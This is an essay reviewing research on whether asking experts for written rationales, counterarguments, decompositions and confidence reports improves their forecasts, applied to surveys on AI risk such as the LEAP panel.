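# Do required rationales and confidence reports improve expert judgments about AI?

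## What would count as an improvement in an expert's judgment?

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for numerical estimates on questions that the available data cannot settle. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence rely on it heavily because the harms that worry them most have never happened, so nobody can measure how often they occur. Survey organisers usually ask experts to explain their answers, cite evidence and state how sure they are, on the assumption that this improves their judgments. Testing that assumption requires first deciding what counts as a better judgment.

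In the May and June 2026 wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median answer of 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters (people selected for their high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments), and 35% among the public.

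An organiser could stop there, or could also ask for any or all of a rationale, a source and a confidence report. A rationale is a written explanation of why the answer is 62% and not 35%. A source might be an incident database or a paper. A confidence report states how sure the expert is, as a probability, a range or a rating. The institute collected rationales in this wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a dashboard of forecasts made by AI models, requires each model to submit a short rationale and its key sources with its probabilities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more demanding procedure, in which each expert writes a rationale for every estimate and gives, in four steps, the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the range contains the true value.

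### Three routes to a better answer

The most obvious way that requiring rationales or confidence reports could help is by changing what experts think. An expert explaining a forecast about AI disasters may notice that she has considered only hostile machines and forgotten faulty software in a power grid, and she may change her number before submitting it. The four-step question, if it works, also changes the expert's thinking. It is meant to reduce overconfidence by making people consider both extremes before they settle on a best guess.

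A rationale can also help the people who read it. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. The researchers shared the written rationales anonymously so that experts could learn from one another's reasoning and resolve disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions.

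Organisers also use confidence reports directly when they combine experts' answers into a result. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) fitted a probability distribution to each expert's central estimate and range, then drew thousands of random samples from those distributions to estimate the total risk. If the experts' ranges are too narrow, the final estimate will look more certain than it should.

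Rationales also let the organiser check answers. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to rate the risk to the welfare of AI systems on a severity scale that had no place for harm to an AI system. The written comments showed that experts had understood the item in different ways, so the researchers left it out of their main figures and warned readers not to take its low ratings as a judgment that the risk was unimportant. The comments didn't make the experts more accurate, but they helped the organisers see which ratings to distrust.

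Each route to improvement needs its own test. A researcher can test whether writing reasons helps the writer by comparing people who had to give reasons with similar people who did not. Testing whether reasons help readers requires comparing readers' answers before and after they read them. Testing whether rationales and confidence reports help the organiser requires comparing a combined answer that uses them with one that ignores them. A requirement can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an eloquent but wrong rationale could mislead readers without making its writer's judgment any worse.

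### How to score a forecast

All of these tests need a measure of accuracy. The usual one comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to report anything other than what they believed. In its modern form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions:

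Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 is the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong. (Brier's own version added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2 and gave figures twice as large.)

Suppose that seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 70% every time is off by 0.3 on the seven that happen and by 0.7 on the three that do not. The squared errors are 0.09 and 0.49, which average 0.21 over the ten events. A colleague who says 90% every time has squared errors of 0.01 and 0.81, which average 0.25, so she is less accurate despite being more confident. She would also have scored 0.25 by answering 50% every time, which means her extra confidence cancelled the benefit of knowing that the events were likely.

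A little algebra shows why this is no accident. If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is smallest when the probability she reports, q, equals her best estimate, p. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.9, the formula gives 0.21 + 0.04. Statisticians call such a score "proper", meaning that a forecaster cannot expect to gain by reporting a number other than her best estimate. Brier wrote that a weather forecaster who likes to put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify it "is fooling nobody but himself".

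But the forecaster who says 70% every time can't tell which seven events will happen. A third forecaster might say 90% for five of the events and 50% for the other five. If all of the first five and two of the second five happen, her score is 0.13, much better than the other two forecasters' scores.

| Forecasts for the ten events | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
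| 70% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% for all ten | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% for five, 50% for five | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) sets out a standard way of splitting the score, which gives the two middle columns. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. The Brier score equals a fixed amount for the difficulty of the questions (0.21 here), plus the calibration error, minus the discrimination.

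*More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) points out that someone who always states the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. The third forecaster in the table is slightly worse calibrated than the first but much more useful. So a finding that a requirement "improves calibration" is good news, but it doesn't show that discrimination improved. Reminding people how little they know might well lower their 90% forecasts to 70%, but distinguishing the events that will happen from those that won't takes information, or better use of it.

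Overconfidence means being surer of one's answers than their accuracy warrants, as when a forecaster says 90% every time but is right less often. Researchers have used the word loosely, and *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates overestimating one's own performance, overrating oneself against other people, and being too certain of one's beliefs, which is called overprecision. Overprecision is easiest to see when people give ranges. If people give ranges that they are 90% sure contain quantities such as the length of the Nile, about nine ranges in ten should contain the right figure. In the studies that Moore and Healy review, fewer than half do. *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, gives a similar figure, as little as 50%.

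Many studies use two-option questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and ask people how likely they are to be right. Moore and Healy warn that on such questions, overestimating one's performance and being too certain of one's knowledge are the same mistake, so researchers cannot separate them using these data. An experiment that corrects overconfidence on two-option questions therefore has not shown that the same method would make people give wider ranges when they estimate a quantity.

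### A probability and confidence in that probability

"How confident are you?" is an ambiguous question once someone has given a probability. An expert who gives a disaster a 5% chance might answer "95%", meaning she is nearly sure it won't happen, or "not very", meaning the 5% is a guess.

An expert can report how likely an event is and, separately, how far new evidence would move that estimate. Suppose two experts both put some type of failure at 20%, one because it occurred in 20 of 100 similar cases and the other because it occurred in 2 of 10. If the next case is a failure and both recalculate the frequency, the first moves to 20.8% and the second to 27.3%. The first expert had grounds for more confidence in the 20%, even though both gave the same probability.

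Some risk analysts report both how probable each level of harm is and how confident they are in those probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a hierarchy of methods in which the highest level uses a family of curves to show both. Saeri and colleagues instead had each expert spread 100 points over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. This records uncertainty about how severe the harm will be but not how confident experts are in their estimates, since an expert with a firm view and one who is guessing could spread their points in the same way.

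Once the outcome is known, the two experts who said 20% get the same Brier score, however confident each claimed to be. A range around a measurable quantity, such as the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031, can be checked against the true figure, but a range around the probability of a one-off event can't, because nobody ever observes the true probability. An organiser can still use this second kind of range to judge whose answer is likely to shift with further evidence, and perhaps whose to weight more heavily, but only indirect evidence can show whether the experts' confidence was justified.

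Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, shows that a probability estimate and the interval around it can change separately. He asked 241 AI language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment, a 90% interval around that probability, and a short explanation. When he set models to reason at maximum rather than medium length, their probabilities hardly changed, but the upper end of the interval rose by 2.7 percentage points.

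### Why agreement is not accuracy

Kauk's main result is also a reason not to treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 human AI researchers who had answered the same question disagreed more, with the middle 90% of their answers ranging from 0% to 70%. If agreement were a sign of accuracy, we would have to trust the models over the researchers, and trust the newest models most, because they agree even more closely.

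Kauk himself thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models learned from overlapping text, which probably includes published polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. If the models are repeating the same opinion, a hundred answers provide about as much information as one.

Human panels are more varied than that, but their members share reading, colleagues and fashions, and averaging their judgments doesn't remove an error they all make. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower AI progress over the previous 18 months than occurred. The superforecasters were among the furthest off, despite their good record on geopolitics.

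When panellists converge, their individual scores can improve while the score the organiser cares about, that of their combined forecast, stays the same. Suppose two panellists give 50% and 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.01, an average of 0.13, while their combined forecast of 70% scores 0.09. If they then talk and both settle on 70%, the average individual score improves to 0.09, but the combined forecast is still 70% and still scores 0.09. If the event doesn't happen, the average individual score also improves by 0.04 and the combined score is again unchanged. A study that reports only how much panellists' own scores improved can thus credit discussion with a gain that simply averaging their original forecasts would have produced.

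Some surveys ask experts to predict what their panel will agree on. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The organisers can eventually score these answers, but only as predictions about colleagues. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argues that respondents to another question of this kind probably thought they were forecasting AI progress itself. The LEAP team changed the wording in its document to match the question it had actually asked, and maintained that the problem does not affect its major findings.

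### Waiting for the answers

Organisers use such devices because the direct questions take so long to resolve. The question about 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage could resolve "yes" at any time, but it can't resolve "no" until 2051. Scoring it early would therefore be misleading, because the forecasters who gave the highest probabilities would look best whether or not they deserved to.

Forecasts of rare catastrophes are also hard to score. LEAP's median expert put the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. If two forecasters gave those two probabilities and no such catastrophe happened by 2030, their Brier scores would differ by about 0.0001, although one thought the catastrophe more than twelve times as likely. Even with less extreme forecasts, one outcome reveals little about skill. *Measuring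 Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that events to which a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 10% will still sometimes happen. Distinguishing skill from luck therefore requires many questions with known answers.

Most of the evidence on rationales and confidence reports comes from outside AI. Psychologists use general-knowledge questions, which they can score immediately. Forecasting tournaments use real events that resolve within weeks or months. One of the largest collections of forecasts with written reasons comes from a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which gave Karvetski and colleagues 424,764 rationales on 498 questions to draw on. It is unclear how well findings from quizzes and geopolitics carry over to AI risk. The tournament's organisers also encouraged forecasters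 to write rationales but did not require them to. If the people who wrote good reasons also forecast well, writing may have helped them, or careful forecasters may just have been more likely to write rationales.

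## Does writing down reasons improve a person's own judgment?

Experiments can answer this question better than tournament records because the researcher decides who has to write reasons. The experiments that best isolate the effect are those in which the writer has nobody to satisfy, since an expert who must defend her number to a reviewer has motives besides being right. When a volunteer writes down reasons for a quiz answer, any improvement can come only from the effect of writing on her own thinking.

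Advice to write reasons down is much older than the experiments on whether it helps. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* quotes Benjamin Franklin's advice to the scientist Joseph Priestley to divide a sheet of paper into two columns, headed Pro and Con, and fill them in over three or four days before deciding. A survey that only asks an expert to explain her answer doesn't ask for reasons against it, and a pair of experiments from 1980 suggests that this omission matters.

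### Reasons for and reasons against

In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) tried to explain why people are too sure of their answers to general-knowledge questions. Earlier studies had found that people were right only about 75% of the time when they said they were 90% sure, and about 80% of the time when they said they were certain. The researchers suspected that people settle on an answer and then look for support, paying little attention to anything against it. If so, having people write down reasons against their answer should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

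In the first experiment, 73 paid volunteers answered two-option questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, they chose an answer and gave a probability, between 50% and 100%, that it was right. For another ten of similar difficulty, they first wrote reasons for and against each answer in a four-box grid and rated the strength of every reason, then chose an answer and gave a probability. This second procedure took about three minutes per question.

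When the 68 volunteers with usable answers wrote down reasons, their share of correct answers rose from 62.9% to 66.9% and their average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%, so their overconfidence dropped from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Their Brier score improved from 0.246 to 0.209. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so before they wrote reasons, overconfidence had cancelled nearly all the benefit of their knowledge. A little under half of the improvement came from better calibration. The rest came from more correct answers and better discrimination, but both of those gains were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

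The result might have come from practice, since the volunteers had always answered the ordinary questions first, or from the extra effort. The second experiment addressed both possibilities and used a much lighter task. Each of 200 new volunteers answered 30 questions in the ordinary way and then 30 more with reasons. This time they chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, and then gave a probability. One group wrote the best reason supporting their answer, another the best reason against it, and a third one of each. In the table, each arrow runs from the figure for ordinary answers to the figure for answers with reasons.

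| What people wrote | Correct answers | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers (first experiment) | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One reason supporting their answer | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One reason against their answer | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One reason of each kind | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.012 → 0.006 |

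Writing a supporting reason had no effect. Koriat and colleagues think this is because people already have supporting reasons in mind when they say how sure they are. These volunteers also did extra work, so the result counts against effort as the explanation for the gains in calibration. Practice doesn't explain them either, because calibration didn't improve from one set of ordinary questions to the next.

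Writing a reason against one's answer did improve calibration, although people found it surprisingly hard. Eleven of the 66 volunteers in that group wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. (The improvement remained statistically significant when they were put back.)

Koriat and colleagues concluded that only contradicting reasons helped, but the table shows that calibration error fell by 0.006 both in the group that wrote only contradicting reasons and in the group that wrote one reason of each kind. The improvement was statistically significant in only one of the two groups, which is weak evidence that one instruction works and the other doesn't. A follow-up provides better evidence against the mixed instruction. In it, 44 more people wrote one reason for each answer before choosing, and they were no better calibrated than on their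 own ordinary questions. The researchers noticed that people who had to write both kinds often gave a contrary reason that merely qualified the supporting one, such as "it sounds Roman, but I'm not certain". The four-box grid, which was harder to fill in that way, gave the largest gain.

Volunteers who filled in the grid wrote an average of 18.3 reasons in favour of answers and 13.4 against over the ten questions. Their confidence in the answer they chose rose with the strength of the first reason they gave for it (a correlation of 0.66), but was unrelated to the strength of the first reason they gave against it (−0.02). This suggests that people ignored an objection when deciding how sure to be, even though they had just written it down and rated its strength.

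Koriat and colleagues suggest that having to write objections improved calibration by lowering people's confidence in general, while their supporting reasons still determined which answers they felt surer about. If so, writing objections mainly improves calibration rather than discrimination, and it helps only people who were overconfident to start with.

An earlier training study by two of the same researchers suggests something similar. Its 12 participants answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and received feedback on their calibration after each session. Their overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0, roughly the same improvement as with the grid, and nearly all of the drop came after the first round of feedback. They seem to have learned to report lower confidence. The improvement didn't carry over to tasks with different content.

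### When analysing reasons makes judgments worse

Other experiments have found that analysing reasons makes judgments worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Students who analysed their reasons or rated every attribute of every course made choices that matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons drew students' attention to poor criteria, while rating every attribute made each student's opinions of the different courses more alike, so they distinguished less well between good and bad ones.

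Disagreeing with experts about jam isn't clearly an error, though. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that thinking about reasons needn't change an attitude for the worse, and that the new attitude might even be better informed. Sports predictions avoid this problem because they can be checked against the results.

The best-known example is Halberstadt and Levine's 1999 basketball experiment, which the statistics magazine Significance recounts. Self-described basketball experts predicted the eight games in one round of the American college tournament in 1995 and 1996. One group had to analyse each game and list three reasons for their pick. The other had to go with their gut feeling and avoid drawn-out analysis. The group that gave reasons picked 65.2% of winners and the gut-feeling group picked 70.4%, a difference of less than half a game per person over eight games. The betting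 market's favourites won 78.1% of the time.

This is weaker evidence against rationales than it looks, because the comparison group was told not to analyse, whereas an expert who answers a survey without giving reasons can still think carefully. Langbehn (2023) also tried to reproduce the result in a master's thesis, *No Evidence That Reasoned Analysis Impairs the Accuracy of (or Confidence in) Sports Forecasts*, and found in five experiments that relying on gut feeling made people neither more accurate nor more confident.

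Halberstadt and Levine offered two explanations for their result. Deliberate analysis may disrupt an automatic skill that experienced fans have, or listing reasons may bring to mind particular facts about the teams that distract from their overall records. Another study that the magazine describes supports the second explanation. A team led by the psychologist Tina Kiesler found that the people who knew most about basketball were the worst at picking winners. The researchers could see from the reasons people gave that the knowledgeable fans relied on their special knowledge and gave too little weight to base rates, meaning how often each team had won in the past.

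Much larger experiments also support the crowding-out explanation. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional games. People who predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting which team would win. The researchers ruled out fatigue, inattention and thinking too hard. They argue that predicting details more readily brings to mind information that is nearly useless for picking a winner, so people give the useful information less weight.

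The pattern also appears where money is at stake. The Association for Psychological Science's *When Deciding How to Bet, Less Detailed Information May Be Better* describes an analysis of 1.9 billion bets placed with a Korean company from 2008 to 2010. People who bet on whether a soccer team would win or lose predicted the outcome better than those who bet on the exact score. Bettors chose which kind of bet to place, so the exact-score bettors may have been worse forecasters to begin with, but the researchers found the same result in laboratory studies.

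If the harm comes from particular details, giving reasons should worsen judgments on some tasks and improve them on others. McMackin and Slovic (2000) tested this in a laboratory study, *When does explicit justification impair decision making?* Explicit reasoning worsened people's judgments on a task the researchers classed as intuitive and improved them on one they classed as analytic. Both tasks had objective measures of quality, so the harm wasn't just a difference of taste.

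In *Justification effects on the judgment of analogy*, Sieck, Quinn and Schooler (1999) suggest that the type of task might matter because whatever people put into words becomes more active in memory and counts for more in the final judgment. On this account, writing helps when the important features of a problem are easy to describe. When they are hard to describe, people write about something less important and then give it too much weight. This explanation fits findings that people solve some puzzles better when they must give a reason for each move, and that describing a face makes it harder to recognise later.

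Sieck and colleagues tested the idea with stories whose deep similarities are harder to describe than their surface ones. In one story, a hunter shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk gives him feathers for his arrows, and in gratitude he promises never to shoot at hawks again. A sound analogy is a story about a small country that sells computers to a neighbour after a failed missile attack and wins a promise of peace. A superficial one is a story about an eagle that gives its feathers to a hunter and is then shot with a bolt that carries them. In experiments with college students, those who wrote reasons before rating how well such stories matched were worse at telling sound analogies from superficial ones. They also rated the matches as sounder overall, probably because people look for similarities more naturally than for differences.

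Reasons don't always lower confidence. Sieck and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Wilson and LaFleur in which people who analysed their reasons for acting, or not acting, in a certain way became less accurate at predicting their own behaviour but more confident in their predictions. Koriat's volunteers, by contrast, stayed equally confident when they wrote supporting reasons.

### Splitting an estimate into parts

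Decomposition is a more disciplined way of giving reasons. The person breaks a quantity into pieces, estimates each one and multiplies them together, instead of writing an argument. For example, to estimate how many pairs of men's trousers American factories make in a year, someone could multiply the number of men by the number of pairs each buys a year, then adjust for imports.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) point out that estimating a quantity by breaking it into parts can easily go wrong. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. They argue that decomposition should help only if the whole quantity is hard to estimate, people make smaller errors on the parts than on the whole, and the errors in the parts aren't all in the same direction.

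They began by re-examining 15 problems from studies published in 1975 and 1988. They measured accuracy with an error ratio, in which an estimate three times too high or too low has an error of 3. For six problems with very large answers, on which people disagreed widely, the typical error fell from 99.3 to 3.0 when people broke the problem into parts. For three similar problems in the older study, it fell from 18.0 to 5.7. The remaining six problems showed no overall benefit, and in five of them the error rose slightly, from 1.8 to 2.3.

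Sorting old problems after the results are known is a weak test, so MacGregor and Armstrong's new experiment is stronger evidence. They randomly assigned 280 people to estimate quantities either as a whole or in parts. All the questions except the one about wheat were about the United States.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error, estimated whole | Error, estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
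| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Athletic shoes made a year (pairs) | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
| Car accidents a year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Men's trousers made a year (pairs) | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
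| World wheat harvest (bushels) | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Decomposition reduced the error on five of the six large quantities and increased it on three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong call the gain on the large quantities roughly twentyfold, but they calculate it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios is the more natural comparison, and it gives a median gain of about fourfold. The gain varied widely, with a fiftyfold improvement for car accidents and an improvement of only about a quarter for athletic shoes.

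The method failed on the question about Argentine immigrants. People's estimates of the parts varied as much as their estimates of the whole, so splitting the problem made it no easier, and the errors compounded. MacGregor and Armstrong had assumed that people would know one of the parts, the population of the United States, but the typical person got it wrong by a factor of about two. The researchers note that in practice an analyst could supply the correct figure.

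Decomposition also made people slightly less confident. Those who estimated whole quantities expected 38.9% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 10.9% did. Those who worked from parts expected 32.6% to, and 9.0% did. So decomposition slightly reduced overconfidence and helped by preventing enormous mistakes, but it didn't make people more likely to get close to the right answer.

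*Decomposition by Causal Forces*, by Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum, found a similar pattern in forecasts of real data series, such as airline revenues and highway safety figures. Splitting the series cut the typical error by more than half in the nine cases that fully or partly met the paper's conditions, and had little effect in the three that didn't. These forecasts were made by applying a formula to past data, so they don't show how splitting a problem affects a person's thinking, but they suggest that the conditions matter outside the laboratory.

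### Trying the results on a forecast about AI

Most of these findings fit one rule. Writing down reasons helps when it makes people use relevant evidence they have but would otherwise neglect, and it hurts when the reasons that are easiest to write down are poor guides to the answer. The rule was fitted to results already known, and it is useful only if someone can tell in advance which evidence people are neglecting.

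The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median answer was 62%. An expert who must explain such an answer will probably describe how the disaster would happen, perhaps through an attack on a power grid. She will have thought of that already, so on Koriat's evidence the explanation should change little. Working out the attack in detail might even make her judgment worse, if it distracts her from less vivid evidence such as how often other technologies have caused losses on that scale. It therefore seems better to ask her for that frequency, and for the best case against her own answer.

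Writing down reasons should do less harm to AI experts' judgment than to basketball fans'. Fans see the results of hundreds of games, so they may have developed a feel for winners that analysis could disturb, but nobody has had that kind of practice at predicting AI disasters. Reasons may also help AI experts less than they helped Koriat's volunteers. Many of those volunteers had probably come across the right answers before, and searching for reasons could help them remember.

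Asking for contrary reasons is riskier when the probability is very small. The panel's median estimate of the chance of a mass-casualty AI catastrophe by 2030, assuming slow progress, is 0.08%. An expert who agrees is 99.92% sure that it won't happen. If writing the case against her answer lowered that to 99.2%, her confidence would fall by less than one point, but her estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, to 0.8%. Koriat's volunteers were too confident by up to ten points, so lowering their confidence was bound to help, but nobody knows whether experts who say 0.08% are too confident or not confident enough.

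Decomposition should suit some AI questions and not others. It should suit estimates of losses from AI-assisted cybercrime in 2031, because the figure could run to billions of dollars and is hard to picture. An organiser could ask experts to estimate total reported losses and the share in which AI played a part, and give them the latest published total as a starting point. MacGregor and Armstrong also suggest trying both versions on a small group first, which doesn't require knowing the answer. If people disagree more when they work from parts, the organiser asks for the whole figure directly.

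There is less reason to decompose the 62% estimate, which isn't extreme. The 0.08% estimate is extreme, but MacGregor and Armstrong tested large quantities and only expected people to have the opposite trouble with tiny ones. A chain of steps leading to catastrophe is also likely to break their rule about errors, since an expert who is too pessimistic about one step will probably be too pessimistic about the next. If she overstates each of four steps by a fifth, her final answer will be slightly more than double the correct one.

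## Does having to justify a judgment to someone else improve it?

The quiz volunteers wrote reasons only for themselves, but somebody will read what experts write in a survey, and that may change how they think. Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. Under process accountability, people expect others to judge how they reached an answer. Under outcome accountability, they expect others to judge how accurate the answer proved, whatever the reasoning. Hybrid accountability combines the two. A survey that asks for rationales creates process accountability, but only a weak form unless the organisers say who will read the reasoning and how they will judge it.

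Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. They concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thinking only when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience must also care about accuracy and sound reasoning rather than a particular answer. Otherwise, people have easier ways to cope than thinking harder.

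### Criticising, pleasing and defending

An experiment in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) shows what those easier ways are. The researchers asked 325 people for their views on affirmative action quotas, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and capital punishment. Some believed their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation, and some of them were told that this person was consistently liberal or conservative. Half wrote down their thoughts before stating a position and half afterwards.

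Two coders then rated the complexity of the thoughts from 1 to 7. A person who mentioned only the immorality of taking a life scored 1, and a person who weighed such a concern against another scored 3. People who also explained how the considerations were related scored higher. The table shows positions on a scale from 1 (conservative) to 7 (liberal).

| Expected audience | Complexity, thoughts written first | Complexity, position stated first | Position, thoughts written first | Position, position stated first |
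|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

People thought in the most complex way when they expected to justify themselves to a stranger whose views they didn't know, and wrote down their thoughts before stating a position. They couldn't guess which objections they would meet, so they tried to anticipate all of them, which Tetlock and his co-authors call pre-emptive self-criticism. People who knew the other person's politics shifted their stated position towards that person's. People who had already stated a position wrote simpler thoughts when they expected to justify it than when they didn't, because they spent their effort on reasons why they were right.

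The order of the tasks mattered a great deal. Everyone who had to justify their views knew they would have to before taking a position, but this wasn't enough without a chance to work through the issue first. A survey that asks for a probability and then an explanation uses the less helpful order. Many AI experts have also published their views on AI risk, and members of a standing panel may have answered a similar question before, so some are already committed when the survey starts.

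None of this measures accuracy, since there is no correct answer on capital punishment. Complex thinking could also make people's judgments worse. But the finding about pleasing an audience seems to extend to professionals. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which staff from several advertising agencies assessed an advertisement. Accountable staff didn't always emphasise the most accurate information, and sometimes favoured what was acceptable to the people they answered to. An AI expert who knows whether the survey's organisers worry about catastrophe is in a similar position.

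### Using evidence that doesn't matter

People who think harder when they have an audience may still think about the wrong things. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to predict another student's grade average. Some knew only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also read facts that an earlier group had judged useless for predicting grades, for example that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. The researchers told everyone to predict 3.0, roughly the university's average, if they found nothing useful.

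Students who had nobody to answer to predicted a grade 0.58 points away from the average when they knew only the hours, and 0.32 points away when they had also read the useless facts. For students who expected a taped interview about their reasoning, the distance fell from 0.62 points to 0.11. They had almost ignored the hours, the only fact that mattered. Their written thoughts show how they gave weight to the useless facts instead. One student took the young man's never having dated anyone for more than two months as a sign of emotional instability, and therefore of poor grades.

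When the additional facts were relevant, such as that the student they were judging found his courses very interesting, accountable students made more extreme predictions than the others (0.78 points from the average against 0.67). This is evidence against the simpler explanation that accountable people play safe and stay near the middle of the scale. The accountable students were using everything they had read, without separating the good evidence from the bad. The pattern was much the same when the students judged how likely a psychotherapy patient was to be a child abuser.

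Requiring experts to cite sources in a survey may lead them to give weight to evidence that is barely relevant. An expert who thinks a reviewer will look for evidence may cite an incident that has little bearing on the question, because it is the one she can document. The citation would make her rationale look better, but she may then let the incident affect her estimate.

### Effects on confidence and on accuracy

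The most encouraging laboratory result on accuracy comes from Tetlock and Kim (1987), *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*. Participants saw how real test-takers had answered 16 items on a personality questionnaire and predicted how the same test-takers had answered others. Participants who knew from the start that they would have to justify their predictions were more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Those who learned this only after reading the answers did no better than those with nothing to justify, because it was too late for them to read the evidence more carefully.

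Accountability seems to do more than make people try harder. Tetlock and his co-authors note that making a task seem more important has been found to increase overconfidence, whereas accountability reduced it.

Later experiments mostly reproduced the effect on confidence but not the effect on accuracy. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) found that process accountability improved calibration in one experiment and discrimination in another, but overall accuracy in neither. This is possible because a modest gain in one part of the Brier score can be too small to detect amid the noise in the total. Ruscio (2000) studied 112 people making clinical predictions and found that accountability made their confidence more appropriate under some conditions but was unrelated to their accuracy.

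In an experiment by Ashton (1992), auditors who had to justify their judgments of companies' bond ratings were more accurate because they were more consistent. An auditor who weights a company's debts heavily in the morning and lightly in the afternoon will make errors even if her average weighting is right. Writing down a reason gives her a rule she can apply to the next company. The benefit may not come from the audience, since Ashton's work suggests that stating reasons can improve such judgments even without social pressure.

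If justification works by making people more consistent, it should help most when a fixed rule gives good answers. De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) tested this in three studies, reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*. In some tasks, each clue added a set amount to the answer, as when every extra bedroom adds the same sum to the price of a house. In other tasks, a clue's effect depended on the other clues. Process accountability led to better judgments than outcome accountability on the additive tasks, but not on the complex ones. De Langhe and his colleagues think people solve the complex tasks by remembering similar cases, and that having to explain oneself doesn't improve memory.

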